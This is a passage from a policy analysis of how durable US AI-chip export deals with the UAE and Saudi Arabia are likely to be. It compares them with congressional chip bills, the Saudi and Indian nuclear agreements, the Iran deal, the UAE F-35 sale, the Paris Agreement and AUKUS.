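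- **Chip Security Act.** Companies would have to track the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). This would apply to chips in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh too, so it would make one kind of monitoring compulsory there. The system that G42 is piloting is voluntary.
- **MATCH Act.** The United States would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines for China. It mainly concerns the Netherlands and Japan, where the leading suppliers are.
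- **Remote Access Security Act.** Commerce would get powers to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. BIS's November 2026 rule tries to do this by requiring licences for the chips. The bill would give it firmer authority, and a Gulf data centre with Chinese customers could lose them.

### The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill

These measures are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach bills that might not pass alone. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes the vote as largely along party lines. *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026) notes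 that Republicans had attached the SAVE America Act, a contested bill on voter eligibility. As of mid-October, the Senate's version had passed only in committee.

The chip measures gained support in November because of a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip exports to China.

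Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. He told senators on 3 December that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang said he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but that Nvidia had followed the export rules. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

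The hearing was about chips reaching China through a company in a friendly country. This is also the main security objection to the UAE deal, though the hearing was not about the Gulf. Warren told the committee that the real questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

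Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to add three of the chip bills to the defence bill. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The package reportedly contains:

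- the AI OVERWATCH Act, with a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern, a 30-day period for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips, and limits on remote access by Chinese companies
- the Chip Security Act, with location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad
- the MATCH Act, which gives allies 150 days to bring their controls into line and makes companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, get American permission to service restricted machines in China

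As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days, and neither chamber had voted on it. The terms could still change before the votes, as they did in 2025, when GAIN AI was dropped at about the same stage. Some conservatives still defend the chip industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued in November that the export measures would harm the industry.

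The chances look better this time. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that Trump wants the defence money and would have to sign almost anything that came with it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65 percent. With Scott's approval, the odds may be higher. Huang also seems to have stopped resisting, since Banks asked him at the hearing why he now supported the bill after Nvidia had spent millions lobbying against GAIN AI.

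If the package became law in December 2026 and its 18-month ban began immediately, the ban would expire around June 2028, before the next president took office, unless Congress renewed it. Even on China, where both parties largely agree, Congress may be setting policy only for the rest of Trump's term.

Of the proposed rules, those on monitoring would affect the Gulf first. Nvidia has already announced that it will require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track processors for American audits. That probably includes G42's cloud business and Humain. A tracking law would prevent Nvidia or a friendly Commerce Secretary from dropping the requirement, and good tracking data could help G42 prove that its chips had stayed where they should.

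The law would also create a procedure that Congress could extend later. Once Commerce has to give the committees 30 days' notice of chip exports to China, a short amendment could add the Gulf. Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027. Trump could veto the amendment, so she would need to attach it to a bill he wanted to sign, such as next year's defence bill.

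### Overturning the UAE rule by resolution

Congress can already overturn a new BIS regulation by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send it their new rules. Senators can't filibuster the resolution, so it doesn't need 60 votes, and 30 senators can force it out of committee by petition. If the resolution becomes law, the agency may not issue a "substantially the same" rule unless a later statute allows it. The president can veto the resolution, as he can one blocking an arms sale.

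The Act appears to cover the July 2026 rule for the UAE. BIS is exempt from the usual rules on public comment but not from the Act, and GAO has applied the Act to the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule. BIS might argue that the Act excludes its list of approved buyers as a rule of "particular applicability", because the list is about particular companies. That would be hard to argue for a rule that also changed the status of a whole country. Congress could not use the Act against Humain's licences, since individual licences are not rules.

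Timing is the bigger problem. Members have about 60 days, not counting long breaks, to introduce a resolution. The period starts when a rule reaches Congress or appears in the Federal Register, whichever is later. The UAE rule appeared on 14 July 2026. If BIS sent it to Congress promptly, the time for a new resolution had almost certainly run out by December.

If a rule reaches Congress during roughly the last 60 days on which either chamber sits in a session, members get a new period to review it early in the next session. That cutoff fell in mid-June in 2016 and in late August in 2020, so a rule from mid-July could come before or after it. The date depends on how many days the House and Senate sit before the session ends, and the chambers' parliamentarians will determine it.

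The other possibility is that BIS never sent the UAE rule to Congress. In 2018 Congress overturned guidance on car loans that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued five years earlier and never submitted. GAO had decided that the guidance was a rule, and the Senate counted the review period from GAO's decision. A member of Congress who wants to overturn the UAE rule could check GAO's database to see whether BIS submitted it.

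Trump would veto even a timely resolution. If Congress overrode him, the UAE would go back to groups D:3 and D:4, and Microsoft, Amazon and G42 would all lose their exemptions there. The Act allows Congress to reject a rule only as a whole, which might deter some Democrats who object only to the Emirati companies.

Nearly all the rules that Congress has overturned under the Act were issued late in one president's administration and overturned after a new president took office who was willing to sign. The July 2026 rule will be far too old to overturn this way by January 2029. But if BIS renewed G42's place on the list in the autumn of 2028, the new Congress could overturn the renewal by simple majorities with the president's agreement. This would hurt G42 more than deletion by BIS, because no later Commerce Secretary could restore substantially the same permission without a new law. The UAE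 would therefore do better to get any renewal well before the summer of 2028.

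## Whether a vote in Congress makes an agreement last: the Saudi nuclear deal and the Iran deal

Involving Congress might make the chip deals more durable. Congress can take part through review, approval or codification. Under *review*, a deal takes effect unless Congress blocks it, while under *approval* it takes effect only if Congress votes for it. Under *codification*, Congress writes terms into a statute, which officials must follow until a later Congress changes it.

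The argument that getting a deal through Congress makes it last assumes that doing so shows members support the deal, that their support will continue into the next presidency, and that this support will make the deal harder to end. Congress has had no formal part in the chip deals, but it has had one in nuclear agreements with Saudi Arabia, Iran and India.

### How section 123 works

American companies cannot export a reactor or its fuel to Saudi Arabia until the two governments have an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A "123 agreement" normally must meet nine conditions meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. For example, the partner must keep American nuclear material permanently under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards (monitoring and inspections), and needs American consent before enriching it. The United States has 26 of these agreements,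 according to Menton's *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026).

The president sends the signed agreement to Congress with an assessment of the proliferation risk. The foreign affairs committees then have 30 days to consider it, and Congress as a whole has another 60. The statute, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Atomic Energy Act Provisions on Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, counts only days of "continuous session", which excludes any break of more than three days by either chamber. If a Congress ends before the 90 days are up, the president has to submit the agreement again to the next one.

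The agreement can then take effect unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents need a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as they do for arms sales.

A nuclear cooperation agreement needs a resolution of approval from Congress only if the president has exempted the partner from one of the nine conditions. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) distinguishes these exempted agreements from non-exempted ones. The Saudi agreement is non-exempted, so it can take effect without a vote.

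### The Saudi nuclear agreement

The two governments had negotiated on and off for more than a decade. Washington wanted Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment, which can make fuel for reactors or for bombs, and to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear sites. Saudi Arabia resisted both, and the Trump administration dropped the demands, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the deal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, one of the two cabinet members who put the agreement to Trump, had co-written a bill requiring both conditions when he was a senator.

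In a non-binding 2008 memorandum, Saudi Arabia stated its intent to buy nuclear fuel on the international market instead of enriching its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). That was close to what Washington wanted, but by 2019 the Saudi energy minister wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment. The promises Saudi Arabia made in return for chips are probably non-binding too.

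Energy Secretary Chris Wright and his Saudi counterpart signed the 30-year nuclear agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers", a term meant to favour American companies, though the two governments can agree to add others. IAEA inspectors get access at 24 hours' notice to the sites where the two countries work together, but apparently not to undeclared sites elsewhere.

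The agreement could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium later. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment makes commercial sense. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich to 5 percent, the usual level for power reactors. After a further study, it could enrich to 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The agreement does not commit the United States to supplying the technology.

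Two side letters to the Saudi deal remain classified, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who read the classified part, said it included a blank page labelled "to be filled in later" (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman's *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal* (2026)).

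On 23 July, the day after the signing was announced, Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, found that the demand threw the deal's future into doubt. The administration then submitted the agreement unchanged, while saying that the condition still applied. The detailed written agreement evidently did not stop Trump from adding a major demand a week after he approved it.

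On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) projected that the agreement would come into force later that month, only weeks before this Congress ends and the congressional review period would have had to start again. A restart would have delayed the deal but probably not stopped it, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and Democrats will not have that in either chamber in January.

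If the agreement does take effect this way, Saudi Arabia will know little about how much support the agreement has in Congress. Republican senators John Kennedy and John Barrasso voiced concerns about it, and Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, had wanted the stricter conditions in 2025, but none of them had to vote for it. In March 2026 Ed Markey and six colleagues, none of them Republicans, introduced the *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate, which would have required Congress to approve the agreement. Approval would have put a majority on record behind it, but the agreement might not have passed.

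### What the next Congress could still do

Once the agreement is in force, Congress can no longer pass a resolution of disapproval under section 123. It could pass an ordinary law against the agreement, but Trump could veto that, so the Democrats' best chance would be to attach restrictions to a bill he wants to sign.

From fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2025, Congress limited the use of Export-Import Bank funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the kingdom accepted stricter non-proliferation conditions. Lawmakers could restore those limits as a first step. This would probably slow reactor sales without ending them, since Saudi Arabia could look for other finance.

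Congress could also put conditions on export licences, as it did with China. Its 1985 resolution approving a 123 agreement with Beijing barred reactor exports until the president certified that China had met certain non-proliferation conditions. No president did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998, so American companies could not sell China a reactor for about the first 12 years of the agreement.

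*The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* (Squassoni, 2026) suggests similar conditions for Saudi Arabia, including a presidential certification that its nuclear sector is free of corruption. That would be an obvious model for a Democratic bill on the UAE's chips.

The next president will probably decide the most disputed question, whether to agree to enrichment. If the agreement takes effect in December 2026 and the study of enrichment starts at once, the study will finish around December 2028, a month before the inauguration. The new president could then refuse to agree to enrichment without breaking any American promise. Squassoni also argues that supplying enrichment equipment could trigger American sanctions under an existing arms export law, so even a president who wanted to allow enrichment might need help from Congress.

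### The nuclear agreement and the chip deal compared

| | Saudi nuclear agreement | Saudi chip deal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding agreement under the Atomic Energy Act | Memorandum, probably non-binding |
| Role of Congress | 90-day review | None |
| Public text | Main agreement and safeguards text, but not the side letters | Short official summaries |
| Safeguards | IAEA inspections at joint sites | Security and reporting conditions that BIS sets |
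| Duration | 30 years | Not stated |
| How the United States could end it | Formal withdrawal, or refusing export licences | Dropping the promise, or refusing export licences |

On paper, the nuclear agreement is much stronger than the arrangement for Humain's chips. Just Security classes 123 agreements like this one as congressional-executive agreements. Other 123 agreements, including the UAE's, let either government leave with a year's notice. Because the text is public, a Saudi official could show a later administration its exact terms, including how much notice an inspector must give. Humain has no comparable document for its chips.

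The difference is smaller for deliveries. The agreement allows trade but does not oblige the United States to sell anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, has to license each reactor export, and the Act requires the executive branch to give its judgment first. A president who disliked the deal could withhold that judgment and leave Saudi Arabia with an agreement but no reactor, much as a Commerce Secretary could leave Humain's applications undecided.

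A president would have a commercial reason not to do this. Before the agreement, Saudi Arabia had approved Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian bidders for its first two reactors, so it could plausibly buy elsewhere. Humain would find it harder to replace Nvidia's best chips. So Saudi Arabia has more leverage over reactors than over chips, whatever Congress has done.

The UAE's 123 agreement of 2009 bans enrichment, but a side document promises the UAE terms "no less favorable" than those for other countries in the Middle East. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE can ask Washington to discuss changing its own agreement. The published chip framework has no equal-terms clause, so the UAE would have no such claim if BIS later gave Saudi buyers better terms.

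### Iran: a deal that Congress reviewed but never approved

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama's administration treated the deal as non-binding, so it needed no vote in Congress. But Congress had already insisted on a review, passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in May 2015 by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House.

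The Act covered any nuclear agreement with Iran, whether or not it was legally binding. Congress had 60 days to review the text in this case, and during that time Obama could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed by statute. Congress could then approve the deal, reject it, or let it go ahead by doing nothing.

Majorities in both chambers opposed the Iran deal, but its opponents needed more than a majority to block it. On 10 September, a Senate motion to end debate on a resolution rejecting the deal failed 58 to 42, two votes short of the 60 it needed, and two later attempts also failed. Four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, voted with the Republicans. On 11 September, the House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal. The 42 senators who voted against ending debate would also have been enough to uphold a veto.

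In March 2015, before the Iran deal was finished, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's benefits depended on sanctions waivers that the president had to renew every few months. Trump renewed them several times after taking office, then announced on 8 May 2018 that he was leaving the deal and restoring the sanctions. His administration also revoked the licences that let Boeing and Airbus sell aircraft to Iranian airlines. Iran was complying with the deal at the time, according to the Arms Control Association.

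The Review Act gave Congress no say over the withdrawal, but it did give members a quick way to bring the sanctions back themselves. Trump made that option available in October 2017 by refusing to certify the deal, but the Republican Congress did not use it. Members who had voted against the deal two years earlier apparently did not want to be the ones to end it.

Congress's review of the Iran deal probably did not cause the US withdrawal, since Trump had campaigned against the deal. But it did not prevent the withdrawal either, and it left him with a record of majorities in both chambers opposing the deal. This is a bad result for a partner state. If a future Congress reviewed the UAE chip deal and a majority voted against it but could not override a veto, shipments would go ahead, and the next president could cite the vote as a reason to stop them.

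When the Biden administration tried to revive the Iran deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American officials answered that a president could not give one. The 2015 Act came up again in 2026, when senators were pressing for the secret terms of Trump's framework with Tehran, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

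### India: a deal that Congress voted for

India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its 123 agreement needed an exemption, which required a vote in Congress. George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh announced the plan in 2005. Congress passed a law in 2006 setting the conditions, then approved the finished agreement in autumn 2008, by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

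The agreement is still in force after four changes of president. Two of Bush's successors, Obama and Biden, had voted for it as senators, which gives some support to the idea that a vote creates defenders for a deal. But both parties also wanted India as a partner against China, and neither had much reason to leave. Julian Nyarko's finding that treaties outlast executive agreements is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because a deal that can win 86 senators probably has the support to last anyway.

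The vote did not bring the trade that Bush's officials had promised, and no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008. A liability law that India passed in 2010 put off foreign suppliers, and India did not rewrite it until late 2025. India still got much of what it wanted, because the deal also opened the way for it to buy uranium from other countries. In the terms used for the chip deals, the agreement has been very durable in law but has brought American reactor makers almost nothing in practice.

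Even this agreement, which both chambers of Congress approved by large majorities, gave India no legal right to American fuel. Its text included assurances that Bush had already given about reliable fuel supply, but when he sent it to Congress he explained that these were political commitments, and that including them had not made them legally binding.

### Laws that deny chips and laws that would guarantee them

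Codification would address that gap directly, but members of Congress have mostly used it to block chip sales. Under the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a president who wanted to sell top-end chips to China would have to persuade Congress to change the law. According to Khawam, even loosening the technical thresholds after their 24-month freeze would require agreement between departments, consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

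None of the main chip bills would give a partner state similar protection. They do not require BIS to license any chips for G42 or Humain. The closest provision, the exemption for trusted American cloud providers, protects only the providers. If Microsoft decided to send its chips to Texas instead of Abu Dhabi, the UAE would have no claim under the law.

One reason is that a ban is easier to draft than a guarantee, which has to cover what happens if the buyer breaks the rules, a war starts or chips run short. Members of Congress also risk more by promising chips to a Gulf monarchy than by denying them to China.

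Congress has nevertheless written promises of supply into law for other goods:

- **Natural gas.** Since 1992, the Energy Department has had to approve gas exports to countries with a qualifying free trade agreement "without modification or delay". When Biden paused new export approvals in January 2024, the pause covered only other countries.
- **Military equipment.** In December 2023, Congress directed the State Department to exempt Australia and the United Kingdom from most arms licensing once it found their export controls comparable to American ones. The exemption began the following year.
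- **Arms for Taiwan.** The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to making defensive weapons available, but leaves the quantity to the president and Congress.

The gas law is the most useful model for a partner state because it stayed in force under a president who wanted to slow exports. A chip version could require BIS to approve applications for named buyers up to a yearly limit, as long as each buyer had passed an independent audit. A Commerce Secretary who opposed the deal could then no longer delay Humain's applications. She would have to show that Humain had failed its audit or ask Congress to repeal the law. The bill would also have to limit her power to block sales by letter.

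The protection would last only as long as Congress kept it. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to India's nuclear plant at Tarapur. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries without safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license more fuel in 1980, Jimmy Carter overrode it. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop him, but the Senate allowed the shipment by a margin of two votes. Two years later, about a decade before the American commitment was due to end, Ronald Reagan's administration arranged for France to take over the supply.

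## What happens to such deals when the administration changes

Five later presidents inherited the Kennedy administration's 1963 promise to supply India with nuclear fuel, and each decided how far to honour it. A new president who dislikes an inherited deal can cancel it openly, slow it by withholding permissions, renegotiate it, or let it lapse. Partner governments often can't tell which is happening for a year or more.

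### The F-35 sale to the UAE

The closest precedent for the chip deals is the agreement by Trump's first administration, in its last months, to sell F-35 stealth fighters to the UAE. No Arab country flew the F-35, and the UAE had wanted it since at least 2011, when its officials asked for classified briefings on the jet, according to the Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*. The UAE got its chance in August 2020, when it agreed to establish normal relations with Israel.

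The UAE arms package was worth about $23 billion, including up to 50 F-35s for $10.4 billion, up to 18 armed Reaper drones for about $3 billion, and $10 billion of munitions. Opponents forced Senate votes on the jets and the drones on 9 December 2020 and lost both, by 47 to 49 and 46 to 50. The votes split largely along party lines, and Rand Paul was the only Republican to vote against the sales (Wrigley and Abramson 2021, *UAE Arms Sales Survive Senate Vote*). Chris Murphy, who led the 2025 attempt to block helicopters for the UAE, said he was eager to take a closer look at the 2020 sales with the incoming Biden administration.

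The two governments signed letters of agreement at the end of Trump's first term. The *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021) dates the signing to Tuesday 19 January 2021, while Air Force Times (2021), citing Reuters, puts it a day later, about an hour before Joe Biden's inauguration. The letters set the cost, technical specifications and delivery schedule, so they were much more exact than the 2025 chip framework.

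A week later Biden's Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, confirmed a freeze on arms sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. He called such reviews "typical at the start of an administration" (Binnie, 2021). At his confirmation hearing, Blinken had also promised "a hard look" at commitments that Trump's team made to win Arab recognition of Israel, according to The National. In a statement on the US review of the F-35 sale, the Emirati ambassador wrote that the UAE had anticipated a review, as in previous transitions (Al Otaiba, 2021).

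In April 2021 the State Department announced that the sale of jets and drones to the UAE would go ahead. *U.S. Still Seeks Major UAE Arms Sale* (Abramson, 2021) reported that the department was still discussing what the UAE must do "before, during, and after delivery", and that any jets were several years away. Congress could have blocked them at any point before delivery, and two Democratic senators had already introduced a bill to attach conditions. In August an Air Force official still described the jets and drones as on hold (Trimble, *UAE Deals Remain In Limbo Under Biden Review*).

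The hardest problem was the UAE's ties to China. Huawei had agreed in 2019 to supply the UAE's 5G phone network, and American officials warned that a dense network of its towers near an air base could track the jets and their crews. In 2021 American intelligence agencies also judged that China might be building a secret military site at a port near Abu Dhabi. The UAE stopped the construction but denied that the site was military.

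In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35s, days after it bought 80 Rafale fighters from France. AP reported that Emirati officials blamed American limits on how and where they could use the F-35s, which they considered a violation of their sovereignty. The Pentagon replied that its requirements applied to every buyer and were not negotiable. The Soufan Center (2021) put more weight on China, writing that Emirati officials were balking at limits on their relations with Beijing.

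The UAE may also have been bargaining in 2021, as an American source told AP at the time. It had bought French Mirage jets shortly before it agreed in 1998 to buy American F-16s, and warned that it would look elsewhere again if Washington refused the upgrades it wanted. It got a better F-16 than the US Air Force had. The same approach failed in 2021. Grant Rumley of the Washington Institute thought the UAE had less leverage then because Biden's officials were less enthusiastic about the sale than Trump's.

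Biden never cancelled the F-35 sale to the UAE. A senior American official called the government "fully committed" to it in November 2021, but the UAE walked away from the talks the following month. In September 2024 a senior Emirati official ruled out reopening them for the foreseeable future, whoever won the American election, according to Reuters' *UAE does not plan to re-open F-35 fighter jet talks with US* (2024). By then, almost four years after the two governments signed letters of agreement, the UAE had received no F-35s.

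It's hard to know how much of this was due to the change of president. The Pentagon's fears about Huawei would have existed in a second Trump term, and the Emirati official blamed technical requirements and costs as well as the operating restrictions. But a president who had staked his reputation on the sale, as Biden had not, would have had more reason to overrule the Pentagon.

Like the F-35 sale, the chip deals involve the UAE and worries about China, but chips arrive much faster than jets. An early proposal put the first F-35 delivery in 2027, so when Biden took office, the letters were signed but no jets had been delivered. A president who takes office in January 2029 will probably find tens of thousands of Nvidia chips already running in Abu Dhabi. The UAE has also accepted more American conditions for the chips, including audits of its chip buyers, whereas in 2021 it would not accept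 American terms for the jets.

### The Paris Agreement

Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in September 2016 without a Senate vote. Unlike Biden with the F-35 sale, Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the agreement and stop carrying it out at once. But the agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and required them to wait another year after giving notice. Trump's administration gave notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019, and the exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025).

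Biden signed the papers to rejoin the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office, and the United States was back on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. Trump ordered a second exit on the first day of his second term. His order treated the exit as effective as soon as the United States gave notice, but the United Nations applied the agreement's one-year notice period, and membership ended on 27 January 2026.

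The Paris Agreement's notice rules kept the United States formally in the agreement for more than three years after Trump first announced the withdrawal, but they could not force his government to cut emissions. A binding chip deal might leave the UAE in the same position as the other countries in the Paris Agreement, with a US partner that is still legally in the deal but not carrying it out.

Paris was an executive agreement, and there is little dispute that a president can withdraw from one on his own. In January 2026 Trump announced that he would also leave the 1992 climate convention on which Paris rests, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Senate approved that convention, and scholars disagree about whether he can leave it without the Senate (Inside Climate News, *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*). The courts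 may refuse to decide, as they did over the Taiwan defence treaty in 1979.

For a partner state, the Paris Agreement is the worst pattern for a chip deal to follow, because the American position on it has reversed with every change of party since 2017. Other governments could keep cutting emissions while the United States was outside the agreement, but a Gulf company that had built a data centre around American chips could not easily wait four years for the next friendly president.

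### Deals that new presidents kept

AUKUS is the security partnership under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and the United Kingdom. Biden announced it with the British and Australian prime ministers in September 2021. In 2023 the three governments agreed that Australia would buy at least three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, and Congress authorised the transfer that December.

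Trump's Pentagon opened a review of AUKUS in June 2025 because American shipyards were building too few submarines for the US Navy. Trump backed the plan when he met the Australian prime minister that October, and the review ended without cancelling it. By then the governing party had changed in all three countries. Australia had promised $3 billion for American shipyards, and both American parties wanted help against China.

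AUKUS has not yet delivered a submarine. Under the 2023 law, the president must certify at least 270 days before a transfer that the transfer will not weaken the American undersea fleet. Whoever is president in the early 2030s will have to make that certification, so Australia too depends on a decision by a president who has not committed to the deal.

The UAE's F-16s are an older example. Bill Clinton approved the sale in 2000, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35*, and the jets arrived under George W. Bush. The UAE later flew them on American-led missions in Afghanistan and Syria. Trump has also kept the UAE's title of "major defense partner", which only India had held before. Biden conferred it in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2024), and in July 2026 BIS cited the defence partnership among its reasons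 for easing chip exports.

| Deal | What later presidents did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North American Free Trade Agreement, 1994 | Bush and Obama kept it, and Trump threatened to leave | Renegotiated |
| F-16s for the UAE, 2000 | Bush delivered them | Kept |
| Nuclear agreement with India, 2008 | Obama, Trump and Biden kept it | Kept |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Trump left in 2018 | Cancelled |
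| Paris Agreement, 2016 | Trump left, Biden returned, Trump left again | Cancelled twice |
| US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), 2020 | Biden kept it | Kept |
| F-35s for the UAE, 2021 | Biden reviewed the sale and added conditions | Stalled |
| AUKUS, 2021 | Trump reviewed it and went ahead | Kept |
| Microsoft's chip licences for the UAE, under Biden | Trump left them in place | Kept |

These nine well-known deals can't show how often presidents break promises in general, because the routine agreements that every president renews get little attention. The table does suggest that presidents are more likely to cancel deals they campaigned against, unless American industries depend on them. Trump had campaigned against both of the deals he cancelled. He had also campaigned against the North American trade agreement, but American farmers and carmakers depended on it, so he settled for a renegotiated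 version that he could claim as his own.

The deals that survived a change of administration mostly had supporters in both parties, or American companies that would have lost money if the deals had ended. Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia have a similar stake in the Gulf chip deals, and would all object to a ban on exports to Abu Dhabi. But no Democrat has much reason to defend G42, and several have already called its chips the product of corruption.

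### Research on new leaders and old promises

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), by Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, studied military alliances between 1919 and 1989. It found that states were more likely to break alliances when a new leader relied on different groups in society from the old one, as when power passes from a party of landowners to a party of workers. This was mainly true of states that were not democracies.

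In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), Mattes, Leeds and Royce Carroll found a similar pattern in United Nations General Assembly votes since the Second World War. A new leader whose base of support differed from the predecessor's tended to shift the country's votes, and the shift was larger outside democracies. A democratic leader usually needs broad support to win office and faces a legislature and courts once there, which limits how far policy can swing.

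By this measure, the chip deals should be at higher risk if a Democrat wins in 2028 than if a Republican does, because only the Republican would have the same base as Trump. The Gulf monarchies should be steady partners even though they are not democracies, because power in each passes within one ruling family.

Research finds that democracies are better at keeping their commitments, but this finding applies poorly to chip deals. It depends on the limits that a democratic leader faces, and Congress has exempted BIS from most of them. A president who signs a military alliance, by contrast, has usually had to persuade the Senate first.

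The studies also measure things other than chip supply. Governments rarely break alliances, and they do so in public, but a government that lets licence applications pile up may never announce anything, so a study that counted broken promises would miss it. UN votes capture small changes of direction, but a vote has almost no consequences for a country, while each chip decision is worth billions of dollars to companies that lobby hard over it. Most of the alliance data also come from the Cold War, when fear of the other side held many alliances together.

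### Reversals within one administration

Trump's second administration has repeatedly reversed its own chip policy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would allow them again. In December it agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200, and in January 2026 BIS changed its rules to match. China was no less of a rival by then, but Trump's officials had come to think that it should run its AI on American chips, and the Treasury was to collect a 25 percent tariff on the sales. As Khawam pointed out, earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over national security controls.

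China's response shows how a buyer may react to reversals in US policy. After the H20 came back on sale, Beijing told its companies not to buy it, and it hesitated again over the H200. Beijing cited security concerns, though Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for better chips. BIS granted H200 licences in May 2026, but in the second quarter sales of the chip to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Gulf buyers have no chipmakers of their own to protect, so they would probably keep buying after a reversal, but they would also have less protection against the next one.

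In June 2026 BIS reversed itself within three weeks. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic announced that BIS had written to it demanding a licence for any foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it had taken both models offline for everyone. On 26 June it reportedly got permission to offer Mythos 5 to a group of approved companies and agencies, and on 30 June it announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls.

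The episode matters to the Gulf because the letter covered every country. A data centre in Abu Dhabi with all its chips in place and validly licensed could still have lost these models overnight. None of the published chip documents promises access to particular American models. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) noted that BIS had long told companies that its rules did not cover providing computing power, and that the letter might point to a more aggressive BIS.

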